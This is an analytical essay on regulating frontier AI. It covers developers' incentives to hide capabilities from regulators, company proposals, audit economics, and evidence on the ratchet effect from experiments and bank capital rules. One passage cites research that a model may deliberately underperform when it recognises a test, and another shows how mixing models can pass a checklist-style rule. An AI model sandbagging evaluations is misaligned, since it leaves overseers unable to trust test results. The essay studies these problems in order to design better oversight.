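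An entrant that would win the new market recommends approval even if its product is harmful, because it has nothing to lose. The regulator learns nothing about the product's quality from that advice. The incumbent would have to give up its current profit, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a product better than today's. The regulator can therefore believe an incumbent that favours approval. An incumbent's opposition is harder to interpret, because the technology may be harmful, or it may be good but likely to make an entrant the winner.

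Competition makes that second possibility more likely. Suppose each firm has an even chance of developing a product better than the existing one, and a cautious regulator approves a new product only if the incumbent recommends it. With n firms, the chance that at least one has a better product is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The incumbent has the best product one time in n, so the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

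| Number of firms | Chance that some firm has a better product | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

Unless the regulator is extremely averse to harm, it eventually switches to approving by default, because the best of many products will probably be good. It then refuses only if no firm recommends approval. Harmful technologies can be approved because the regulator ignores the incumbent's warning whenever an entrant lobbies for approval.

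Callander and Li's main historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator could not test this claim and restricted FM, which delayed its widespread use for well over a decade. RCA then captured much of the benefit.

One remedy in the model is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly on the new technology, which can make the incumbent willing to recommend the technology even if an entrant will take the market later. Another is to let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product. Callander and Li concede that such takeovers could leave entrants with no reason to innovate, because the incumbent pays them nothing in the model.

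They also limit their results to claims that a regulator cannot verify. The model does not cover hard evidence, such as a hacking score that a government institute can reproduce, or technologies that a regulator can try out safely on a small scale. It does cover predictions that next year's models will escape human control and claims that releasing a model's weights to the public would do irreversible damage.

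The model suggests that regulators should discount, but not dismiss, a leading AI developer's warnings about technologies that would help its competitors. A warning deserves more weight if it reduces the developer's own sales. Anthropic's warnings about its own AI system, Mythos, deserve some of that extra weight, although they also advertised what Mythos could do.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked for

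In 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* called for developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their test results. It proposed combining thresholds for compute, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, but gave no figures. Start-ups would be exempt. Developers would do their own testing, and the government would have no power to stop a release.

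All three companies published plans for federal rules in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation, which would exclude competitors' unevaluated systems from government work.

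Anthropic (2026) now asked for independent evaluators and a way for the government to block or deter dangerous releases. It listed several ways to limit that power, one of which would let the agency act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. That limit would be a form of commitment, but Anthropic also wanted the agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and it expected the requirements themselves to change.

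Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an industry-funded body overseen by a federal agency. Auditors would at first check only whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Companies could address the findings before the auditors finished their report. The report would then go to the new body in confidence.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Outside checks | Power to stop a release |
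|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those that use over 10^25 FLOP and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Independent evaluators review models and risk reports | Yes, with several possible designs |
| OpenAI | Those with the "most capable" models, with no figure | CAISI evaluation before release and a yearly audit | No |
| Google | Those that use 10^26 FLOP, until a capability standard replaces this | Yearly audits of procedures, and later of models | None specified |

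Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower than Google's, but its financial conditions limit the duties to large companies. A laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earned $100 million and spent $400 million on research would be exempt from Anthropic's scheme but covered by Google's, which has no revenue floor.

The burden of OpenAI's plan depends on a threshold that nobody has set. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the plan's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups that try to reach the frontier. Khan also points out that developers would influence the tests, because CAISI would design its methods with them and rely partly on their measurements. A developer that helps decide what counts as dangerous can lower its own compliance costs without changing the law.

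In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that would test the models themselves. Developers would submit them voluntarily at least 30 days before release, and testing could become mandatory once it had proved effective. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised it. Their support suggests that they expected the plan's costs to be low or to fall largely on others. One analyst Kahn quotes called the proposal "self-serving", while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to its voluntary start and asked for a clear path to mandatory rules.

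### The smaller firms' objection

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argues that lawmakers often choose thresholds that accidentally cover small companies. In the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller calls any fixed compute figure a "time bomb". He puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about four quadrillion operations a second, roughly a thousand times that of chips from ten years earlier. At that speed, a single chip would need about 79 years to perform 10^25 operations, while a chip a thousand times faster would need about a month.

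Start-ups also build on models that others have trained. If a company adapts an open model to legal work, a law has to specify whether the original training counts towards the company's total compute. Counting it could put a small firm over the threshold, and the firm may not know how much compute the original developer used. Thresholds based on training cost can also cover small firms. An earlier New York bill set them at $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total, but a16z points out that some very small teams raise more than $100 million.

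Andreessen Horowitz prefers a revenue threshold because a company with large sales can usually afford lawyers. It admits that this measure is imperfect too, citing a company with few employees that reached an annual sales rate of $500 million in about 15 months. The firm would rather regulators target harmful uses than model development. Like the large developers, it has money at stake, since a revenue threshold would exempt start-ups in its portfolio even if their models were as capable as anyone's.

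Anthropic's combined test avoids much of this objection, because a small firm that crosses an outdated compute threshold would still be exempt. The objection applies more to Google's scheme until a capability standard replaces the compute figure. A capability standard would solve the problem of outdated thresholds, but it would also tie the developer's duties directly to its test results, which would restore the incentive to hold back.

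### Self-interest and conviction

A self-interested explanation is that the three companies asked for rules they could meet more cheaply than other developers could. Google notes that most frontier laboratories already have the safety frameworks it would require. OpenAI's plan would also displace state laws on the same risks, so a stricter federal rule could reduce its total compliance costs. Anthropic would accept displacing state laws only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in its own proposal.

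A developer may ask for stricter rules because it sincerely believes they are needed, which is the explanation Amodei gives in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic supported transparency first because detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He then took Mythos as evidence that the risks had arrived, and he now compares frontier models to aircraft that must pass safety tests before they fly.

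A developer may also ask for a strict law because it prefers one to unpredictable orders. ARI (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that by August the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases based on unspecified criteria. A demanding statute that lists violations and gives developers access to the courts could be easier to deal with than such orders. A developer could want this even if it neither cares about safety nor wishes to harm competitors.

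Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Anthropic changed its position after new evidence of danger, but that evidence came from its own leading model, at a time when the company may also have been well placed to pass strict tests. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds that all three developers had walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over the previous two years. They may never have meant to keep those commitments, but a sincere developer could also find that competition makes voluntary promises too hard to keep, and want a law that binds everyone for that reason.

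The financial floor in Anthropic's proposal, which exempts small companies, is somewhat more informative about its motives, because a company trying to keep small entrants out would have no reason to exempt them. The exemption reveals little about Anthropic's intentions towards its large competitors.

Developers' willingness to share safety methods would be a better test. In Puller's model, sharing removes the advantage that a stricter standard gives the innovator, so a company that wants to burden its competitors should publish its results and keep its methods secret. OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, but what developers then share would be stronger evidence than the request.

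Lawmakers could also learn why a company supports a bill by proposing amendments that keep the rule equally strict but remove the cost advantage, for example by having the government pay for smaller developers' evaluations. A company that cares about safety should still support the bill, while one that wanted to raise its competitors' costs would have less reason to.

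## What changes when the regulator cannot cheaply observe true capability?

If a regulator doubts a developer's claims, it can test the models itself or pay someone else to do so. The verification cost is the amount it must spend to learn a model's true capability. Audits make concealment riskier, but the regulator has to decide how many it can afford, and developers will try to predict that decision.

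### Audits and fines

In the earlier licensing example, concealing a strong model costs the developer 30 in lost sales, and revealing it leads to a rule that costs 45 after discounting. Now suppose that an audit exposes concealment with probability p. The developer then pays a fine of 60 in present value and has to meet the strict rule after all, so exposure costs it 105 on top of the lost sales. Concealing pays only while

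30 + 105p < 45,

which means while p is below 1/7, or about 14%. Without any fine the limit would be 1/3, because a developer that gets caught has given up sales for nothing.

The cheaper concealment is, the more often the regulator has to expose it:

| Cost of concealing | Exposure rate needed, fine of 60 | Exposure rate needed, fine of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 4% |
| 20 | 24% | 7% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% |
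| 0 | 43% | 13% |

A company whose only fault is testing its model's hacking ability too lightly is close to the bottom row. The table gives rates of exposure, not of auditing, so if auditors find a hidden capability only half the time, the regulator has to audit twice as many developers.

A regulator that relied on very large fines to save the expense of more audits would sometimes ruin an honest company. A developer may miss a capability in good faith, and an auditor often cannot tell a poor test from a dishonest one.

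### What is the truth worth?

Suppose that 40% of developers have highly capable models. Each of these models causes expected harm of 100 if unregulated, and a strict rule prevents that harm at a cost of 50 per developer. A regulator that could identify the capable developers would apply the rule only to them, for an average loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20 per developer. A regulator that cannot tell developers apart must treat them all alike. Applying the rule to everyone costs 50 per developer, while applying it to no one leads to an average loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the regulator does best by regulating no one. Identifying the capable developers would therefore save 40 − 20 = 20 per developer, and the regulator will not pay more than that for a test.

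The value depends on how uncertain the regulator is to begin with:

| Share of developers that are highly capable | Loss without information | Loss with full information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |

A greater danger raises the value of information only up to a point. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the regulator would apply the strict rule to everyone and lose 50. Full information would reduce the loss to 20, so it would be worth 30. It would still be worth 30 if the harm were a million, because it could save only the cost of regulating the 60% of developers whose models are harmless. A regulator that fears a catastrophe therefore has more reason to regulate everyone than to pay for expensive tests, as long as the rule works.

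An imperfect test is worth less than a perfect one. A test that finds three quarters of the capable models, and never wrongly flags a model as capable, is worth 15. If developers hold back in response to the test, it finds fewer capable models and is worth even less.

### Why a regulator stops auditing

Besides revealing what a model can do, audits can deter developers from hiding it. To show this, we can combine the two earlier examples and assume that a concealed capability still does its harm, for instance because users find a way to unlock it. An audit costs 10 and always reveals the model's true capability. The regulator announces that it will audit slightly more than one in seven of the developers that report weak models.

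Every capable developer then reveals its model. Only the 60% with weak models report weakness, so audits cost an average of 0.6 × 10/7, or about 0.9 per developer. The total loss falls from 40 to about 21. A regulator that could commit to this policy would gain from it even if each audit cost 200, ten times the value of the information, because it would need so few audits.

Once all developers are honest, these audits only confirm the developers' reports. Each audit still costs 10, so the regulator is tempted to spend the money elsewhere. Developers that expect this start to conceal their true capability again.

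Without commitment, some capable developers conceal their capability, and the regulator audits some of the reports of weakness. Catching a concealed model saves the regulator 50, since it replaces a harm of 100 with a rule that costs 50. An audit costs 10, so it is worth ordering only if at least 20% of the reports of weakness are false. False reports reach that share when 37.5% of capable developers conceal. These concealers are 15% of all developers and the honestly weak are 60%, so 15 out of every 75 reports of weakness are false. The regulator audits one report of weakness in seven, which leaves capable developers indifferent between concealing and revealing. The average loss is 27.5, compared with about 21 under commitment.

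| Cost of an audit | Share of capable developers that conceal |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 15 | 64% |
| More than 20 | 100% |

When audits are cheaper, developers conceal less, because the regulator is willing to check even when few of them are lying. The share of these reports that the regulator audits stays at one in seven until audits become too expensive to order at all.

### How to pay the auditors

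A government can delegate evaluation to private auditors and pay them in a way that keeps them doing it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government licenses private regulators, much as the FRONTIER Act would license verification organisations, and every AI company must use one. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good evaluation tools and staff. Companies see this decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely or cut corners to finish sooner.

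Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it learns that the regulator missed something. In the main example, investing costs a regulator 1, the payment is 1.2, and a regulator that invests detects 60% of unsafe behaviour while one that doesn't detects none. Their formulas then give these profits per company:

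| What companies do | Bounty, invests | Bounty, does not | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always cut corners | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, investing is never profitable. A bounty above about 1.67 would make it profitable if companies cut corners regardless of the regulator, but companies that adapt to a good regulator give it no violations to catch. The auditors have the same problem as the regulator that audits honest developers. Under the vigilant incentive, investing is profitable in the last row, where it matters most.

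Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly copy peers who earn more. With bounties, regulators learned not to invest, and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invested when companies would otherwise cut corners and society would prefer that they didn't.

Some regulators still gave up. If companies come to act safely out of habit, a regulator that invests nothing earns 1.2 instead of 0.2 (first row), so regulators become lax and unsafe behaviour returns. A higher payment keeps more regulators at work, but some of that work is where the risk is low, and there they slow companies down for little benefit.

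In the same simulations, a government agency that did the auditing itself deterred all the unsafe behaviour that society would want to prevent, but caused far more unnecessary delay. However, the simulations assume that the agency always audits at full strength, which real agencies find hard to keep doing when their audits find nothing.

Vigilant incentives also depend on the government finding out some other way what the private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this requires strong public monitoring of AI companies. For small failures, the government can wait for complaints and incidents, which are easier to observe than capabilities. After a catastrophic failure, taking the money back would come too late. Private regulators might also avoid a business in which they can lose their pay over one oversight, and companies may pay more to regulators they expect to be lenient.

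### Which rules can a test enforce?

A regulator that sees a model's answers but not its inner workings can enforce only certain rules, even if it audits diligently. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies which ones.

In this setup, each provider knows whether its AI model complies. To enter the market, it pays a fee, C, and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, depending on its test results. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to expect to earn no more than C, so that it stays out, and every compliant provider to expect to earn more than C.

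Such a menu exists if and only if the set of prohibited behaviours is closed and convex. Specialists in imprecise probability call this a credal set. A behaviour is the probabilities with which a model produces each possible test result. The prohibited set is convex if every random mixture of two prohibited behaviours is also prohibited. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so that a model exactly at the limit breaks the rule.

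Convexity is necessary because a mixture of two models cannot earn more on average than the better of the two. Suppose that models A and B would each earn at most C on average under some licence. A provider that uses A for a share λ of its answers and B for the rest earns λ times A's average plus (1 − λ) times B's, which is also at most C. Any licence that is profitable for the mixture must therefore be profitable for A or B alone. If the rule permits the mixture but prohibits A and B, no menu of licences can admit the mixture and keep out both models.

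Regulation can easily go wrong when the regulator has difficulty observing true capability. For example, a hypothetical safety rule might prohibit any service that solves at least 40% of a set of hacking tasks or at least 40% of a set of biology tasks.

| Service | Hacking | Biology | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% | No |
| Model B | 10% | 60% | No |
| A and B, chosen at random for each question | 35% | 35% | Yes |

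The third service passes, although half of all hacking questions still go to a model that solves most of them. Checklists usually have this weakness because failing any one item breaks the rule, and the set of all failing scores is rarely convex. The regulator can close the gap by prohibiting all the mixtures too, but that would shut out an honest provider whose single model scores 35% on both tests. It could instead limit a weighted average of the scores, which a test can enforce, but the average may not reflect what the regulator cares about.

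In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, the regulator prohibited three patterns of results, and a provider mixed them in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence, while one that tested against all possible mixtures of the three did not.

For the second, they trained two image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. One classifier often relied on the background, which the regulator wanted to prevent, and the other did so less. The fee was 15 and the cap 250. The compliant provider's licence reached the cap, while the other provider never recovered its fee. The two classifiers were almost indistinguishable except on hard cases, such as a waterbird on land.

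The third experiment simulated a fairness rule. The regulator's estimate was biased against providers, so some providers close to the limit stayed out. However, those that broke the rule still could not expect to make a profit.

The theory also links the accuracy of a test to the money at stake. If a test wrongly passes a bad model with probability α, and a pass is worth R, a provider with a bad model will apply whenever αR exceeds the fee. With the figures from the bird experiment, the test must wrongly pass no more than 6% of bad models. For an AI model that could earn $1 billion after a $10 million fee, the limit would be 1%. But stricter tests also fail more good models, and if a test is too strict, compliant providers stop applying.

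No AI law caps a company's revenue according to its test scores, though Singh and colleagues note that penalties could have the same effect. Their theory also assumes that providers calculate expected profits and that models behave the same way in tests as in use. The theory leaves out the ratchet effect because its rule never changes.

### Why capability is expensive to measure

Because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation, an auditor that wants to rule out a capability has to try as hard as a determined user would. For a sense of scale, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in March that its standard suite had about 230 tasks and that each model typically attempted each task eight times (METR, 2026). That comes to more than 1,800 runs per model, mostly on software tasks and without any effort to hide anything.

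Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model can solve nearly all of them, the suite is saturated and no longer shows the limit of the model's ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

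METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Someone has to establish how long such tasks take people, and if three experts each attempted 100 tasks of 27 hours, they would work 8,100 hours in total, or about four person-years. Many important abilities can't be tested with checkable answers. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its own researchers had to score the results (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

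A regulator with a fixed threshold needs to know a model's current capability, which is less certain than the trend across models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation of the method. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were systematically wrong. A model measured at 20 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from 9 to 46 hours, so its developer could dispute almost any threshold in that range.

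Equal steps on the time-horizon scale do not mean equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

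Regulators need further testing to be sure that a model almost never fails, or almost never succeeds at something dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring what a model can do with 99% reliability would take many more tasks, which would also be harder to design. These difficulties help explain why legislators rely on training compute instead.

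### The price of access

The best recent record of what an outside evaluation takes comes from METR's study of how much AI contributes to research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a person-year for one question at one company. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 staff and depends mainly on philanthropy.

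Half a person-year costs little compared with a frontier model, but the delay matters more. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, which means they grow by about 60% in eleven weeks. A regulator that relied on such an assessment would be judging models that the developer had already surpassed.

The answer was also imprecise. Bot Mutiny reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Methods that took less work had done worse. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

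More access changed METR's judgement of whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator relying only on developers' published reports could easily have missed this.

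Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

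That reason is plausible, but it doesn't apply to a regulator that can keep secrets, because it could see everything and publish only its conclusions. Where the law gives the regulator no right of access, the developer largely decides how much it costs the regulator to measure true capability. In the audit example, if the developer raised the cost of an audit from 10 to more than 20, the regulator would stop auditing altogether, even if the developer hid no results.

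Even a regulator with a right of access may underestimate a model's capability. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

Evaluators who work permanently inside a company could assess its models with less effort, since they would not have to relearn its systems for each new one. McCandlish mentions embedded outside evaluators as part of Anthropic's commitments, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of them, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #197*. Both companies are offering this access voluntarily, so they could narrow it if the evaluators' findings began to lead to stricter rules.

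## What do experiments and other regulated industries show?

Researchers looking for the ratchet effect, like regulators, cannot tell that people are holding back unless they know what those people could have done. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning ability to the participants or measuring it first. Studies of real industries need a second source of information, such as the interest rate a bank charges on a loan it has reported as safe.

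### Hiding ability in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues recruited 159 students in France to play firms and workers. In each round, a firm rents a campus food stand to a worker for one week and then for two more. One worker in three is highly able, but the firm sees only how much its worker produced in the first week.

An able worker earns 35 points in that week by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. If the firm concludes that the worker is able, it can charge a higher rent for the next two weeks, which cuts the worker's earnings over those weeks from 70 points to 34. By hiding their ability, the worker therefore gives up 12.5 points that week but can avoid losing 36 over the next two.

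Able workers chose high output 93% of the time when the game ended after the first week, but only 38% of the time when it continued. They had good reason to hold back, since firms charged the higher rent after 92% of high outputs and only 12% of low ones.

Charness and colleagues then added competition in two ways. In one version, two firms made offers to each worker, and in the other each firm could choose between two workers.

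| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers who chose high output in the first week | 38% | 100% | 88% |
| Firms that charged the higher rent after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Average earnings of able workers, in points | 80 | 104 | 44 |

Able workers stopped hiding their ability in both versions, but for different reasons. With two firms bidding, a worker who had revealed high ability could nearly always avoid the higher rent by switching firms. With two workers per firm, the rent went up almost every time, but a worker who produced little might not get the stand again, so there was less to gain from hiding. Competition between workers also left them much poorer.

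Neither version closely matches AI licensing, because developers cannot switch regulators within a market and do not compete for a limited number of licences. Government contracts are limited, however, so a developer that hopes to sell to the state has some reason to show what its models can do.

The experiment is small. Only 14 people played able workers in the version without competition, and four of them always revealed their ability. Hiding became more common over roughly the first ten rounds, as the players learned how the game worked. Charness and colleagues also describe a 1998 experiment in which most participants naively revealed their ability and the other side often failed to exploit it. A 1999 experiment did find the effect among Chinese students and factory managers, but they too needed time to learn. AI companies employ lawyers and policy staff, so they would probably learn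 faster. They would still have no reason to hold back from a regulator they did not expect to react.

### Holding back at a threshold

*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) used a real task instead of a choice between "high" and "low" on a screen. People in Texas stuffed envelopes for a university alumni association, which then mailed them. Participants worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents an envelope in the first.

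One group also earned 20 cents per envelope in the second period, however many they had finished in the first. Cardella and Depew used this group to estimate how much people could produce when they had no reason to hold back. A second group knew that anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second. For someone with average ability, stopping at 29 meant giving up about $1.12 in the first period to protect about $4.46 in the second.

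In two further conditions, participants worked in groups of seven, and all seven had their pay cut if at least four of them went over 29. Some of these groups could talk for three minutes beforehand.

| Condition | Average output, first period | Finished 29 or fewer | Finished exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay never cut | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Pay depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
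| Pay depends on the group, no talking | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Pay depends on the group, talking allowed | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

The last column supports the earlier prediction that AI models would cluster just below a compute threshold. More than a third of the people whose own output determined their pay stopped at the limit or one envelope short of it.

The group results are relevant to rules that apply to a whole industry. In silent groups, most workers produced at full speed and hoped that others would hold back, so output hardly fell. When groups could talk for a few minutes, much of the restriction returned, although nobody could see who kept to an agreement. Cardella and Depew suggest that regulators could judge an industry by its collective results, because antitrust law discourages companies from agreeing to hold back. The antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive wants would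 weaken that protection if it let developers discuss which results to produce or report.

A state-of-the-art standard gives each developer even less to gain from holding back alone. The standard follows the best result in the industry, so it rises when any one developer reveals a better safeguard, even if all the others hold back. But when only three or four companies are close to the frontier, they can reach a tacit understanding to hold back more easily than strangers can.

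Holding back also reduced later output. In the second period, people whose pay had depended on their own output finished 39.8 envelopes on average. Some of them were now earning less per envelope, which might have discouraged them, so Cardella and Depew ran another condition in which everyone's pay per envelope fell to 10 cents regardless of output. Those participants still finished 43.6 on average. The difference of about 9% is a minimum estimate of how much output the first group lost by practising less. A developer that puts little work into safety methods or elicitation, to avoid the consequences of the results, would likewise be worse at both when it needed them.

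The main weakness of this experiment is that the cut was automatic and everyone knew the limit, which resembles a published compute threshold but not an official who decides case by case. The result for groups that could talk is also less certain than the others, because the difference from the first condition fell just short of statistical significance when Cardella and Depew compared average output session by session.

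Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Cardella and Depew cite a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period if low output could earn them a higher rate per tree afterwards. They also cite a study that found signs of reduced effort among American teachers whose bonus targets depended on past results, and a study of farm contracts that found little evidence of the effect.

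### Executives whose targets rise

Senior managers are a better comparison for an AI company than envelope stuffers, because they know far more about their business than the people who set their targets. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test whether rising targets discourage managers. Targets rose after good performance, as in earlier research. But managers who had done well in one year tended to describe their next target as easier to reach, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts.

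A target can rise and still become easier to meet. Suppose a division has a profit target of 100 and earns 120 because it has found a permanent improvement. If head office raises the target to 110, the division can beat it by 10 without further effort. The target has risen by half of the excess, which in Weitzman's terms is a revision rate of a half, but the manager is still better off than before the improvement. Matějka and colleagues also use a model to show that tests in earlier studies could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

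Their result was stronger where successful managers had more private information about the future and where long-term commitments were more credible. Companies seem to reward such managers by leaving them some slack, and a manager who expects this has less reason to hide a good year. IESE (2015) describes research on a company with hundreds of branches, which found that targets also work better when they account for comparable employees' results. Branch employees then have less reason to fear that their own good year will count against them.

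The surveys measure how difficult managers think their targets are, which may differ from how difficult the targets really are. Head office also has reasons to be generous, because it shares in the profit and wants to keep its good managers, whereas a safety regulator gains nothing from a developer's success and may think that slack is dangerous. The study does show that a requirement that rises after good results isn't enough to prove a ratchet effect. The company must also end up worse off than if it had performed badly.

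### Banks that measure their own credit risk

Bank regulation resembles AI regulation more closely, because banks run the tests that determine their own obligations. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Before 2007, German banks needed the same amount of capital for every unsecured company loan, however safe the borrower. The Basel II rules then let them use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the loan required.

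Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened using the central bank's records of large loans. Of 1,603 banks, only 45, including the largest, adopted the new method. These banks moved one group of loans at a time, after a supervisor had approved the model for that group. For several years, the same bank therefore estimated risk for both loans it had moved and loans it had not, but only the estimates for the moved loans determined how much capital it needed.

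Many companies borrowed from more than one of these banks. A company's probability of default is the same whoever lends to it, so two banks should give similar estimates. But for the same company in the same year, banks reported a probability 22 to 29% lower when the estimate affected their capital requirements. That reduced the capital a bank needed for a typical borrower by about an eighth.

From 2008 to 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans where the estimate counted, but between 2.1 and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. Where the estimate did not count, banks were accurate or slightly too pessimistic.

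The gap was widest where underreporting paid best. Because of the shape of the Basel formula, lowering a very small probability saves much more capital than lowering a large one by the same amount. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four equal groups by reported risk:

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100, from reports | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
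|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest mistakes would explain only part of this pattern. They would make the loans with the lowest estimates riskier than reported, because those loans would include many that a bank underestimated by accident. But they would also make the loans with the highest estimates safer than reported, which did not happen. If the rules had used actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital in total, 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans.

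### Did the banks know?

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. That suggests their loan officers knew about risks that the reports left out. But Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from companies' accounts, and could do so for only a small fraction of their data, fewer than 12,000 yearly loan records.

Behn and colleagues also consider an innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a customer, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the records include its estimate but not the losing banks' more realistic ones. They accept that this may have happened, but think the interest rates suggest it isn't the full explanation. Inflexible rules are another possible cause, since banks could not freely adjust a model once a supervisor had approved it. But among the banks that used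 their own models, those with more discretion reported lower risk relative to their eventual losses.

Supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and the approved models were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. Their risk estimates were still too low on average, and the bias was larger for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. When a bank moved existing loans to the new method, its estimates hardly changed. A sudden drop would have attracted attention, while an optimistic judgement about a new borrower was hard to question.

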